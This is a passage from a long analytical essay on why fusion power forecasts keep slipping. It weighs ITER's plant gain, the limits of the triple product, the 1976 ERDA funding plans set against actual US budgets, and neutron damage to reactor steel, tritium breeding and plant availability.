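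ITER's planned figures show how much the other uses matter. The machine should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. Krivit (2018), in *Appendix A ITER Power Values*, reproduces a web page that sets out the rest of the sum:

- The heating systems are about 40 per cent efficient, so 50 megawatts of heating takes 125 megawatts of electricity.
- Other equipment brings the steady demand to about 200 megawatts.
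- Neutrons set off further reactions in the surrounding materials, which raise the heat output by about 20 per cent, to 600 megawatts.
- A steam plant that converted 33 per cent of this heat would generate about 200 megawatts of electricity.

The plant gain is then about 1, so a machine that multiplies its heating power by ten would produce about as much electricity as it uses. Converting the 50 megawatts of heating power back to electricity as well would add only about 16 megawatts.

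Other estimates of ITER's power demand give a lower plant gain. ITER's *Feeding the beast* puts the demand during plasma shots at three to four times the 100 megawatts that Tore Supra needed. ITER's 2001 design limits allow the magnets and heating systems alone to draw a nearly steady load of up to 400 megawatts while the plasma burns. At 400 megawatts, the plant gain would be 0.5. ITER's *Power supply* gives a range of 110 to 620 megawatts for the whole site, with the upper figure reached in 30-second peaks.

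All of this is hypothetical, because ITER is an experiment and will not generate electricity. An ITER press text (2024) also gives a figure of about 200 megawatts of electric power if the machine ran continuously and were connected to the grid, but this does not subtract the power the machine would consume. A reader could easily mistake the 200 megawatts for surplus, when by the figures here there would be little or none.

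A commercial plant would need a better plasma and more efficient equipment. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that magnetic designs need a Q of at least about 20, and that laser designs need at least 100 because their lasers waste most of their electricity. If half the heating electricity reaches the plasma, a Q of 20 gives a plant gain of about 4. As an intermediate milestone, they suggest a machine that releases as much fusion energy as the electricity it draws, which they compare to the Wright brothers' first flight. ITER would meet that milestone easily if it drew 200 megawatts, and narrowly if it drew 400.

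Scientific breakeven is not strictly necessary either. If a machine recovered 95 per cent of its output as electricity, and 90 per cent of the electricity it reused reached the plasma, it would have a plant gain of about 1.3 with a Q of only 0.5. Steam turbines are far less efficient than this, so the calculation applies only to designs that generate electricity directly from the plasma. A company with a low scientific gain is therefore not necessarily further from a working plant than one with a high gain.

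### What the triple product leaves out

The triple product is a proxy measure, a number people track because they can measure it and think it reflects progress toward their goal. A good proxy rises as the goal gets closer, is hard to raise in other ways, and covers whatever part of the work will take longest.

The triple product was a good measure by these tests for most of fusion's history. A physical law connects it to energy gain, and researchers can compare it across very different machines. In 1969 the best tokamak's triple product was more than 100,000 times too low for ignition, so no power plant was possible until the plasma improved. But the connection with gain holds only within a range of temperatures, roughly 10 to 30 keV for magnetic machines, and some of the most impressive results fall outside that range.

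TFTR set its triple-product record in 1995 with the plasma at 43 keV. It produced 2.8 megawatts of fusion power from 17 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.16. Nine months earlier, it had reached a gain of 0.28 with a triple product a third lower. JET's best gain, in 1997, also came with a much lower triple product than TFTR's record. Wurzel and Hsu attribute the TFTR record to its exceptionally high temperature and use the two machines to illustrate the limits of the triple product as a measure.

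Plasma can also be too cold for its triple product to show how close it is to breakeven. In 2018 MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that crushes a magnetised cylinder of fuel, reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, about the level needed for breakeven in a realistic tokamak. Its temperature was only 2.6 keV, far too low for breakeven. Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* describes anything below 4 keV as extremely challenging for a power plant. Wurzel founded that website, so it is not an independent check on his articles, but the point follows from Lawson's balance.

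The triple product can also fall as experiments get closer to the goal. When the fuel in a laser experiment ignites, it heats up and blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. The laser shots with the highest gains therefore have lower triple products than some earlier shots that failed to ignite, and Wurzel and Hsu stop using the measure for laser experiments beyond ignition.

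These faults are fairly easy to correct, since anyone can check the temperature or the gain directly, but the omissions are harder to fix. Wurzel and Hsu call a high triple product necessary but not sufficient for commercial fusion, since it leaves out costs, repairs and the other conditions outside the plasma. They mention one refinement, the Sheffield parameter, which also accounts for how much plasma pressure a machine gets from a given magnetic field. Stronger fields cost more, so this parameter reflects some of the economics, but it still describes only the plasma and its magnets.

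The triple product leaves out some reactor requirements that conflict with it, so a team that tunes its machine for a record may move away from conditions a power plant could use. *The Negative Triangularity Tokamak Path for Fusion Pilot Plants* (2026), which argues for a different plasma shape, holds that a reactor must combine high plasma performance, an exhaust of heat and particles that the walls can survive, and a plasma that operators can reliably reproduce and sustain. Existing ways of running a tokamak tend to improve one of these while worsening the others, and none yet meets all the needs of a reactor.

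Even without such a conflict, the proxy can improve without bringing the goal closer. Suppose a plant needs a good enough plasma, which is ten years away, and a wall that can withstand it, which is thirty years away. If researchers halve the time to the plasma, their published results will improve faster than ever, but the plant will still be thirty years away. A forecaster who follows only the plasma results will expect the plant far too soon.

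Fusion researchers knew about this risk while the records were still rising. In January 1992, two months after JET's record triple product, an article in Physics Today (1992) called the life of a reactor's inner wall an important economic issue. It added that a full materials development programme would need an intense source of 14 MeV neutrons, which researchers did not have.

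## The view that fusion was never given the money

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on governments that never paid for the programmes those dates assumed. Paz-Soldan answers the joke that fusion is always thirty years away by saying that much of the time it was "funded at a sub-critical level". American fusion budgets rose sharply during the energy crisis of the 1970s and fell sharply when oil became cheap again. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion’s History*, argues that every large rise and fall in support followed an outside event, and that scientific success alone never produced a lasting increase. Dean, who helped run the American programme in the 1970s, describes the decline in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), and in another article blames "a weak-willed government".

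On this view, the early dates for fusion were conditional on funding that never came, so nobody has tested them. Richard Post's 1971 forecast already depended on growing budgets. In 1976 the US government published a much more detailed forecast, which gave the cost of meeting each date.

### The 1976 plan

That forecast is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), a programme plan from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which soon became part of the Department of Energy. Dean chaired the group that prepared the plan. The planners could not decide how much the country wanted fusion or what it would pay, so they set out five funding paths, which they called Logics. The table gives the total and average yearly costs, in 1978 dollars, from fiscal year 1978 until a demonstration reactor starts up.

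| Path | ERDA's name for it | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Level of effort research | Perhaps never | None given | None given |
| Logic II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

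ERDA warned that on Logic I, "a practical fusion power system might never be built". The "fusion never" plot, a chart of the funding paths, is named after this warning and circulates online. LastTechAge's *The MFTF-B story* (2013), for instance, takes its copy from Wikimedia Commons rather than from the plan.

ERDA worked out the aggressive path in the most detail. Princeton's TFTR would start in 1981. A machine to test ignition would follow in 1985, an experimental reactor producing net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Each of the last three would take six or seven years to build, and ERDA would review the evidence before committing to the next one.

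ERDA's original figures support the case for more money in one respect. The moderate path finishes seven years later than the aggressive one and costs more in total, because a slower programme has to pay its scientists and run its laboratories for longer.

The original also weakens the case because it shows that the date did not depend on money alone. On the aggressive path, ERDA expected a tokamak demonstration in 1995 if results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If they were poor, the programme would stop to reassess. Results could therefore shift the date by ten years, almost as much as the twelve years between the moderate and accelerated paths.

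### What the United States spent

*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, lists American fusion budgets. In 1978 dollars, spending on magnetic fusion rose from $57 million in 1973, the year of the oil crisis, to $340 million in 1977. It did not reach that level again in the rest of the century. The next table compares two of ERDA's paths with actual spending, converted to 1978 dollars using the price index in the Princeton table.

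| Fiscal year | Moderate path ($ million) | Aggressive path ($ million) | Actual ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1980 | 329 | 528 | 297 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 328 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 279 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 166 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 105 |
| Total, 1978–1998 | 10,949 | 15,514 | 4,634 |

By 1998, when the aggressive path should have delivered a reactor, the country had spent 30 per cent of that path's cost. But early spending was close to the moderate path, exceeding it in 1978 and 1979 and totalling 93 per cent of it over the first five years. The large gap opened in the mid-1980s.

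Rowberg's (2000) history for the Congressional Research Service, *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, shows how this happened. Soon after ERDA published the plan, the administration chose a slower pace than the aggressive path. The 1980 Act called for the budget to double within seven years, after inflation, but Congress did not appropriate the money, and spending fell by 29 per cent over that period. It dropped by another third in 1996. TFTR closed in 1997, and the United States left ITER in 1998 but rejoined in 2003.

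The cuts fell hardest on new machines. The United States kept its fusion laboratories open but stopped building the machines they needed next. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reported that construction spending fell from $114 million in 1982 to $13 million in 1986, while the operating budget rose slightly. In 1978 dollars, the 1986 figure is about $8 million, compared with $332 million for construction on the aggressive path.

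Besides this shortfall, those who blame a lack of money also have to show that the dates were honest estimates, that funding limited the pace of progress, and that more funding would have brought a reactor sooner, roughly in proportion to the increase.

### Whether the dates were honest estimates

ERDA published its assumptions, gave a range of outcomes and admitted that the slowest path might never lead to practical fusion power. This was far more careful than most of the forecasts that gave fusion its reputation for delay. But the planners were also asking for money, and many of the outside experts who advised them worked at laboratories that would receive it.

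The cost estimates were also unstable. In 1979 the Department of Energy told a House committee that a demonstration plant in 2000 would cost $11.9 billion from 1981 onwards, in 1981 dollars. That is about $9 billion in 1978 dollars, compared with $14 billion from 1981 onwards for ERDA's aggressive path. Some of the difference may come from planning fewer machines, since ERDA's total included a second experimental power reactor and three ignition-test machines. Even so, the estimate fell by about a third in three years, which made it a weak basis for setting a date twenty years away.

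A conditional date also becomes misleading if officials keep it after the condition has failed. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (FPAC, 1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and asked for an immediate rise in funding. According to Dean, the committee assumed that the budget would grow from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. In 1993 the Department of Energy requested only $347.6 million for the following year but still gave 2025 as its date (AIP, *Department of Energy FY94 Budget*, 1993). The 1996 budget was $239 million. Anyone who heard the date without the budget assumption would have taken it for an unconditional forecast.

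### Whether money set the pace

The strongest evidence that a lack of money held fusion back is the list of planned machines that the United States never built. These include ERDA's ignition test, experimental power reactor and demonstration reactor. The Department of Energy also cancelled a later ignition machine, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, in the early 1990s. Dean thinks it would probably have achieved magnetic ignition by 2004. The shortage also held back research on reactor materials. ERDA planned to have an intense neutron source for testing them ready in 1981, at a cost of $25.4 million, but researchers still lacked one in 1992.

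The failure to build a machine explains why the programme stopped, but it doesn't show that the machine would have worked. In 1976 the electrons in a typical tokamak were at 1 to 2 keV, and ERDA estimated that a reactor needed about 10 keV. Theory predicted that plasma would lose heat in a significantly different way above 2 keV, but nobody had tested this. ERDA's materials researchers were also responsible for developing "(or inventing)" what a reactor would require for the parts nearest the plasma, which the plan described as an activity with a long lead time. Of the 21 major tasks ERDA listed, 17 were engineering.

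TFTR is a limited test of this view, because Congress did fund it. Rowberg quotes a 1981 committee report that expected the machine to allow "the first major demonstration of scientific breakeven". Breakeven is a gain of 1, and TFTR's best was 0.28. The most expensive American step to be funded fell well short on the physics, and the next steps were harder. Even with full funding, ERDA's pessimistic date of 2005 looks more realistic than 1998, and it still assumes no serious trouble with materials.

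Later plans also put a demonstration reactor further away. The aggressive path put it 22 years away in 1976. The advisory committee's 1990 plan put it 35 years away, as did *A Plan for the Development of Fusion Energy* (2003), from FESAC, the committee that advises the department on fusion. If only money had been missing, the work remaining should not have grown. But smaller budgets and political choices could account for part of the longer wait. The 1990 plan's budget target for 1996 was at most $340 million in 1978 dollars, less than half the aggressive path's average, and the 2003 planners worked to a timescale that President Bush had set.

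### How much time money could buy

Even ERDA expected each year saved to cost more as the programme sped up. Moving from the moderate to the aggressive path would save seven years for about $160 million more a year, while moving from the accelerated path to the maximum effort would save three years for about $625 million more a year. Each machine takes years to build, and its designers need results from the one before. ERDA noted that a faster programme could go ahead without some of these results, but at a higher risk of building the wrong machine.

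Actual spending was not proportional to progress either. Cumulative spending on the aggressive path would have reached $4.6 billion during 1985, the year its ignition machine was due to be finished. The United States had spent that much by 1998 and had no such machine. The estimated remaining cost had not clearly fallen. In 1995 OTA thought a prototype commercial plant might need "several tens of billions of dollars" more, while ERDA's whole aggressive programme had been projected to cost about $33 billion in 1995 dollars.

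Supporters can answer that low budgets buy almost no progress. In 1986 operating costs took 89 per cent of the American fusion budget, which left very little for a new machine however long the programme continued. Some earlier money was also wasted. According to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*, the Department of Energy shut down a large mirror machine in 1986, on the day of its dedication, without ever turning it on.

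Paz-Soldan's word "sub-critical" implies that a fusion programme makes progress only when its funding exceeds some threshold. This fits the record better than the idea that progress is proportional to funding, but it is harder to disprove, because supporters can explain any failure by placing the threshold above the budget. To make the claim testable, they need to name the threshold in advance, as ERDA did for four of its paths.

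### Other countries' money

ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for only a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in working time. The annual budgets OTA gives for the American, Japanese and European Community programmes from 1980 to 1986 add up to about $4.9 billion in 1978 dollars, converted with the American price index. ERDA's aggressive path called for $4.8 billion over the same seven years. Even without the Soviet Union, the world was therefore spending at the rate ERDA thought would produce a demonstration reactor by 1998.

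None of the three programmes built an ignition machine in that time. Each had its own large tokamak, so much of the money went to machines of the same generation. A single programme with all the money might have moved on to the next generation. This is a reasonable defence of the view that fusion was never given the money, but it changes the complaint from the total amount to how it was divided. In the early 1980s, the world's lack of a way to spend the money on one sequence of machines was a bigger problem than a lack of money.

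Steadier funding seems to have led to better experiments. OTA divided each budget by local industrial wages to estimate how much labour it could pay for. Between 1980 and 1986 this measure rose by 35 per cent in Europe and fell by 25 per cent in the United States. Europe's JET later achieved more than twice TFTR's gain. Japan spent about twice as large a share of its national income on fusion as the United States did in the early 1980s. Yet neither Europe nor Japan has built a demonstration plant, so steady funding on that scale was not enough.

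China is now the rival that American supporters of fusion worry about most. In 2024 Senator Martin Heinrich put a CNN article headlined "Now China Is in Position To Win the Race" into the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. If China's programme pulled ahead of similar programmes with less money, that would be good evidence that a lack of money has held fusion back. But when the US National Academies compared national plans in 2019, the official dates showed no such lead. China's demonstration plant was due between 2050 and 2060, as were those of the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea, according to a summary by Lynceans. These are only planned dates, and none has arrived yet.

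Spending totals alone will not settle whether a lack of money held fusion back. In 1986 Europe's fusion budget was slightly smaller than America's in dollars, but OTA estimated that it paid for two thirds more labour. Dollar comparisons with China could mislead in the same way. A better test is whether China completes the machines that the American programme kept postponing, and whether they then perform as designed.

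American plans still depend on money that Congress has not promised. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* does not commit the department to any particular level of funding. Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the department's advanced research agency announced a record $135 million for fusion over 18 months, while President Trump was seeking cuts elsewhere in the fusion budget. The 1980 Act, the 1990 plan and a presidential panel's advice in 1997 all called for sustained increases, and none of them got the money. A forecaster given a date that depends on funding should therefore first estimate the chance of getting that funding.

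## The view that the hardest problems lie outside the plasma

Some critics think that a fully funded programme would still have missed its dates, because other parts of building a power plant are harder than confining a hot plasma. On this view, researchers made visible progress on the plasma because they could measure it in short experiments. A plant also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a supply of tritium and quick repairs. Testing these requires long runs in conditions that no machine yet provides, so there is no comparable record of progress on them.

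### Lidsky's argument

Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, made the best-known version of this case in "The Trouble with Fusion" (1983). He had worked on fusion for about twenty years, and his mentor was David Rose, who made the 1968 forecast. Lidsky accepted that physicists might well ignite deuterium and tritium, but he objected that the resulting neutrons would damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. He thought any such reactor would therefore be "a large, complex, expensive, and unreliable source of power".

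The reactor's size was the sum of its layers. The plasma needed a radius of 2 to 3 metres, and a lithium-filled blanket to absorb neutrons and make tritium, then shielding, then magnets, brought the distance from the plasma's centre to the magnets' outer edge to about 5 metres. The machine would be complex partly because its magnets, close to absolute zero, would sit a few metres from the hottest matter on Earth. Lidsky also calculated that, at equal rates of heat transfer, a fusion reactor's inner wall would receive ten times the neutron flux that fuel receives in a fission reactor.

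In *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999), Weston Stacey, a fusion researcher at Georgia Tech, answered him point by point. Stacey thought that better plasmas would cut the 5 metres to 3 or 4. He agreed that the neutrons were a serious problem, since a fusion reactor makes about three times as many fast neutrons as a fission reactor of the same power, each with about ten times the energy. But he expected only the innermost few centimetres to wear out, about once a year if the wall was stainless steel. He expected parts more than half a metre from the plasma to last as long as the plant. On complexity, he replied that jet airliners are also complex and work well.

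The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks, because airlines and manufacturers learned to make aircraft reliable over millions of flights, while fusion engineers have never had a power plant to learn from.

Stacey argued more convincingly against Lidsky's proposal to switch to fuels that release few or no neutrons, such as hydrogen and boron. At the same plasma pressure, those fuels give 50 to 100 times less power per unit of volume than deuterium and tritium, and they need confinement 25 to 50 times better. They also deposit up to all of their energy as heat on the surface of the wall, whereas in deuterium-tritium fusion neutrons carry 80 per cent of the energy through the surface and spread it through the material behind. Lidsky admitted that nobody knew how to build a reactor to ignite the alternative fuels. He could still be right about the problems with deuterium-tritium fusion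 even if switching fuels would not solve them.

Lidsky was too optimistic about the plasma, since no magnetic machine has reached breakeven more than forty years later. Other critics who share his concerns do not treat the physics as nearly finished. Daniel Jassby, the physicist who wrote the critical essay in *Inference*, doubts both that tokamaks can supply their own tritium and that they will ever reach the gain a plant needs. John Holdren, a former White House science adviser who trained in plasma physics, takes a milder position in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). He thinks the problems beyond breakeven are "not much easier than the breakeven problem itself", and would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

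### What neutrons do to steel

A 14.1 MeV neutron that bounces off an iron nucleus can pass on at most about 7 per cent of its energy, or about 1 MeV, because the nucleus is so much heavier. Knocking an iron atom out of its place in the crystal takes only tens of electronvolts, so the struck atom displaces hundreds more. Most of them drop back into a regular position almost at once. The rest stay squeezed between other atoms, leaving gaps elsewhere in the crystal.

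Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom in the material has been knocked out of place.

The gaps gather into voids, and the steel swells. Swelling usually starts after a delay and then grows in proportion to the dose, according to ASM International (2025), a materials engineering society. Radiation also makes steel deform slowly under load at temperatures where it would normally hold its shape, which can end the life of a first wall, the surface that faces the plasma. The UK's fusion agency, UKAEA (2025), gives a swelling rate of 1 per cent per dpa for steels with the crystal structure of ordinary stainless steel, and 0.2 per cent per dpa for the structure of the steels that fusion designers now prefer. According to Bowden, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering the Next Generation of Industrially Scalable Fusion-Grade Steels*,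 the preferred steels also contain as little nickel, niobium and molybdenum as possible to limit their long-lived radioactivity.

Fusion neutrons also damage steel by producing helium inside it. A fast enough neutron can enter an iron-56 nucleus and drive out a helium nucleus, leaving chromium-53. Helium does not dissolve in steel, so it collects in bubbles, which add to the swelling and can make the metal brittle.

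A reactor's steel would have to withstand about 200 dpa, with 2,000 helium atoms per million metal atoms, at 400 to 700 °C, according to a 2010 briefing to the US government's fusion advisers on the DOE Office of Science website. Designers have commonly assumed that the steel could take 150 to 200 dpa before replacement. A 2025 analysis by Alabdullah and Ghoniem suggests that the real limit may be about 15 dpa, as reported in *First Wall Durability Could Undermine Fusion Economics*, an article in the trade newsletter Commercial Fusion. According to the newsletter, the wall would then need replacing every 12 to 18 months, which implies a dose of 10 to 15 dpa a year.

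By contrast, Commercial Fusion's *Predicting Fusion Blanket Lifetimes* reports a model that predicts an average of 21.7 years between failures for the first wall of a planned Chinese test reactor. The model assumes continuous running, leaves out the stress of repeated heating and cooling, and has had little validation. The two results do not measure quite the same thing, but the wide gap between them suggests that nobody yet knows how long a wall would last.

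### The missing test

Laboratories have exposed fusion steels to large neutron doses. A ProgramMaster conference programme lists fracture tests on one of them, F82H, after about 70 dpa, which equals five to seven years in a power plant at 10 to 15 dpa a year. But fission reactors are the only neutron sources strong enough to give such a dose. Most fission neutrons start with about 2 MeV, and few have enough energy to produce helium in iron, so a steel can reach 70 dpa in a fission reactor with far less helium in it than a fusion wall would have. *High‐flux neutron source for fusion studies* (Physics Today, 1979) already warned that fusion neutrons could do significantly different kinds of damage, even though it expected their flux to be ten times lower than in a fission power reactor.

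ITER will not settle the matter either. According to figures from ThermChem-FW (2024), an American research project on reactor walls, a power reactor's blanket would receive more than 13 times as many neutrons in one year as ITER's will in its lifetime.

IFMIF-DONES, at Escúzar near Granada in Spain, is meant to fill this gap. A 5-megawatt accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at lithium, releasing neutrons with energies close to those in a fusion reactor. Researchers will expose samples to these neutrons and build a database for reactor designers, according to *DONES-ConP1 project* (2024). The match with fusion isn't perfect, because the neutrons come out with a spread of energies. The source does not exist yet, but *Computational materials assessment of the d-Li stripping neutron source* (2025) calculated the damage it would cause in fusion steels, tungsten, silicon carbide and vanadium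 alloys, and found it an adequate match for the damage expected in ITER and two demonstration plant designs.

The project's partners formally began the construction phase in March 2023 and put up some auxiliary buildings first. In 2026 the local council granted a building permit, and IFMIF-DONES (2026) scheduled on-site construction to start in August. IFMIF-DONES has since announced preparatory work for the main building, which will house the accelerator. Around 2024, Fusion for Energy said the facility could be operating by 2034 (*DONES Programme collaboration takes shape*). So far the partners have money for one accelerator. A second would halve the length of every experiment, according to the Ruđer Bošković Institute's *Following Meeting in Japan Key Steps Confirmed for the Further Development*.

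ERDA's 1976 plan scheduled an intense neutron source to be ready in 1981. If DONES starts in 2034, the date will have slipped 53 years over the 48 years between the two forecasts, a slip rate of 1.1. The comparison is rough because the two machines differ, but the test facility's date has slipped at least as fast as the power plant's.

Difficulty alone does not explain the lack of results on materials. In 2025 the European Commission approved €202 million for DONES, about a quarter of its total cost, according to La Moncloa's *The European Commission invests €202 million for the IFMIF-DONES particle accelerator* (2025). The whole facility should therefore cost about €800 million, roughly 4 per cent of the €20 billion or more expected for ITER. Governments could have afforded a neutron source decades ago, but they spent the money on plasma machines. This supports the view that fusion programmes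 neglected materials, but it also means the lack of results is not evidence that the materials problem is especially hard.

### A fuel that has to be made in the plant

Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus, so a plant producing 1 gigawatt of fusion power burns 1.1 × 10²⁸ nuclei, or about 56 kilograms of tritium, in a year at full power.

The world's civil stock of tritium is about 30 kilograms, enough to run such a plant for six and a half months. Almost all of it comes from Canadian heavy-water fission reactors, where it forms as a by-product. Jassby expects the stock to shrink as those reactors close and ITER takes many kilograms. He puts the price at $30,000 to $100,000 a gram, so a year's fuel would cost at least $1.7 billion if a plant could buy it. Nobody can build up a reserve over several decades, because tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years and any stock loses about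 5.5 per cent a year. Sawan and Abdou concluded in *Physics and technology conditions for attaining tritium self-sufficiency* (2005) that every deuterium-tritium power plant, and every test facility after ITER, must make its own tritium.

The plant makes tritium in its blanket, where a neutron that strikes lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium. The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium atoms the blanket makes for each one the plasma burns. Since each fusion reaction releases one neutron, a blanket that turned every neutron into one tritium atom would have a ratio of 1. In practice the steel absorbs some neutrons, and others escape through the openings for heating and repairs. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons when a fast one hits them.

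A ratio of 1 would not be enough anyway. Some tritium decays, some gets stuck in the walls and pipes, and each new plant needs a starting stock from an older one. Leaving aside the tritium that gets stuck,

yearly surplus = (ratio − 1) × tritium burned − 0.055 × tritium held

A large plant with 3 gigawatts of fusion power would burn 168 kilograms of tritium a year and hold 11 kilograms. With a breeding ratio of 1.05, it would gain about 7.8 kilograms a year and could supply a second plant in about a year and a half. With a ratio of 1.01, it would gain only 1.1 kilograms a year at first, and supplying a second plant would take about 15 years. This difference of 0.04 in the breeding ratio would largely determine how fast an industry could grow.

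The amount of tritium a plant must hold depends on how much of the fuel burns on each pass through the plasma. Most of it leaves the plasma unburned, and the plant has to collect it, clean it and inject it again. The table gives this calculation for a 1-gigawatt plant.

| Tritium burned per pass | Processing time | Tritium injected per day | Tritium in processing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
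| 0.36% | 4 hours | 43 kg | 7.1 kg |
| 2% | 4 hours | 7.7 kg | 1.3 kg |
| 5% | 1 hour | 3.1 kg | 0.13 kg |

The percentages come from *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle* (Abdou and colleagues, 2021), which models the flow of tritium through every part of a plant. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, has worked on this problem since the 1980s. The first row is the paper's estimate for ITER if it runs on an equal mix of deuterium and tritium. A power plant with that percentage would have to inject more tritium every day than the entire civil stock contains.

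Abdou and colleagues conclude that designers can be reasonably confident a plant will make enough tritium only if it burns more than 2 per cent of its tritium per pass and processes the exhaust within one to four hours. A 3-gigawatt plant would need about 11 kilograms to start at 2 per cent and four hours, but less than 5 kilograms at 5 per cent and one hour. Today's civil stock could therefore start between two and six such plants if ITER used none of it. Keeping even a day's fuel in reserve, in case the processing system broke down, would make the amount needed to start a plant unacceptably large. Their main conclusion is that current physics and technology will not meet these requirements.

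They also suggest ways to meet them. One is to send most of the exhaust straight back to the fuel injectors without separating the hydrogen isotopes. Another is to inject tritium only into the core of the plasma, as frozen pellets, and to use deuterium alone at the edge. They calculate that this would raise ITER's figure to between 1.8 and 3.6 per cent, but nobody can check the calculation until a machine produces a burning plasma, which is heated mainly by fusion itself. The fuel supply is therefore partly a plasma problem, so the plasma is less separate from the other problems than Lidsky's argument implies.

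Jassby goes further and says that no plant will ever replace all the tritium it burns and loses, but the modelling doesn't support so definite a claim. Thea Energy (2025), a company designing a plant called Helios, found that the ratio the plant needed ranged from 1.03 to 1.23 as it varied one assumption at a time. The company considers the ratios for its likely operating cases achievable but relies on better technology to avoid the upper end of the range. No machine has closed the fuel cycle by making and recovering as much tritium as it uses. Researchers have tested pieces of blanket with laboratory neutron sources, and JET and TFTR recovered tritium from their exhaust. According to Bluemira's *fuel_cycle*, the documentation for a reactor design program, a demonstration plant would be the first machine to show the whole cycle working.

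### Heat, repairs and running time

The fifth of the fusion energy that stays in the plasma eventually has to leave it. In most tokamaks, magnetic field lines guide the escaping particles onto armoured plates in an exhaust region called the divertor. The 2010 briefing put the heat on a reactor's inner surfaces at 1 to 15 megawatts per square metre. The upper figure is about 15,000 times as intense as full sunlight. Tungsten is the most promising armour for pulses of hundreds of seconds, according to ThermChem-FW, but a power plant would have to run for months.

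The choice of armour also affects the plasma. JET replaced its carbon wall with beryllium and tungsten to prepare for ITER, and its results got worse. Jassby reports that metal from the new wall was entering the plasma and the team needed many years to recover JET's earlier performance.

Workers could not go in to replace a worn-out wall. After shutdown, the gamma radiation at the first wall would still be about 500,000 sieverts an hour, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Remote Handling Systems*. A person there would exceed the yearly limit for radiation workers in less than a thousandth of a second. Robots would have to reach between the magnets, cut out sections weighing many tonnes and fit new ones. *The Maintainable Fusion Pilot Plant* notes that the US National Academies want a pilot plant to prove that this can be done efficiently.

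These repairs limit a plant's availability, the share of time it can run. If a wall lasts 12 months and takes three months to replace, availability cannot exceed 80 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would require the robots to finish in about 40 days. A five-year wall with the same replacement time would allow 95 per cent, not counting other downtime.

Low availability also makes it harder to produce enough tritium, because the stock keeps decaying while the plant is shut. If the 3-gigawatt plant with a breeding ratio of 1.05 ran only 30 per cent of the time, it would need about seven years, instead of one and a half, to accumulate a second starting stock. At 10 per cent it would never accumulate one, because the surplus would decay as fast as it grew. Similarly, in the full model of Abdou and colleagues, self-sufficiency is impossible below 10 per cent availability, possible above 30 per cent,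 and achievable with reasonable confidence only above 50 per cent. A steel that wears out early could therefore leave a plant short of fuel as well as running time. Test facilities will be particularly vulnerable, because their designers expect them to break down often.

### Whether the work can run in parallel

Defenders of fusion reply that these are all engineering problems, and that engineers can work on them while physicists finish studying the plasma. In 2022 the White House proposed a ten-year programme like this, with technology development, regulation, supply chains and training all going ahead at once. Victor Gilinsky objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such programmes succeed when the basic components already exist, as they did for the Moon landings. He wrote that nobody yet knows what a fusion power reactor would look like.

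His objection applies to some tasks more than others. Researchers can test steel in a neutron source now, because any deuterium-tritium reactor will produce 14.1 MeV neutrons whatever its shape. But measuring the share of tritium burned per pass requires a burning plasma, and nobody can measure a plant's availability before building it. Working in parallel is also an old idea. When fast breeder reactors were still the main rival to fusion, the National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* recommended work on materials and reactor design alongside the physics, but nobody built the neutron source.

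Some designs try to avoid the need for very durable steel. A liquid has no crystal structure for neutrons to damage, so a thick layer of flowing metal or molten salt could absorb them and also breed tritium. This suits laser fusion best, because the liquid can flow between the explosion and the chamber wall. Even Jassby thinks a metre of liquid would almost eliminate neutron damage to the wall. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) found no insurmountable technical barrier to the components of a laser plant, although it reported large uncertainties about how the whole system would perform. In a tokamak, a solid wall usually has to stand between the plasma and the liquid, so the neutrons hit that wall before the liquid can absorb them.

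The other approach is to accept the damage and make replacement cheap. Inertia, a laser fusion company, plans to use an ordinary steel chamber and replace it about every five years, according to its *What about the “First-Wall” problem?*. Neither the thick liquid wall nor the disposable chamber has been built at the scale of a power plant.

In Britain, UKAEA leads NEURONE, a £12.5 million programme that runs until 2028 and aims to develop a better steel that industry can produce in bulk and that works at up to 650 °C. Its researchers can already make the steel and expose it in fission reactors, but they cannot fully test the helium damage until DONES is running.

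If DONES opens in 2034, the builders of the plants officially planned for 2040 will have at most six years of results, and probably fewer, because they will need to order the steel well before 2040. The first plants will probably be built before anyone knows how long their walls will last. Commercial Fusion argues that pilot plants can tolerate this, because they only have to run long enough to show net energy. Commercial plants cannot, so even if a pilot plant opens on time in 2040, the first plant able to run most of the year could come many years later.

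## The view that the field settled too early on the tokamak

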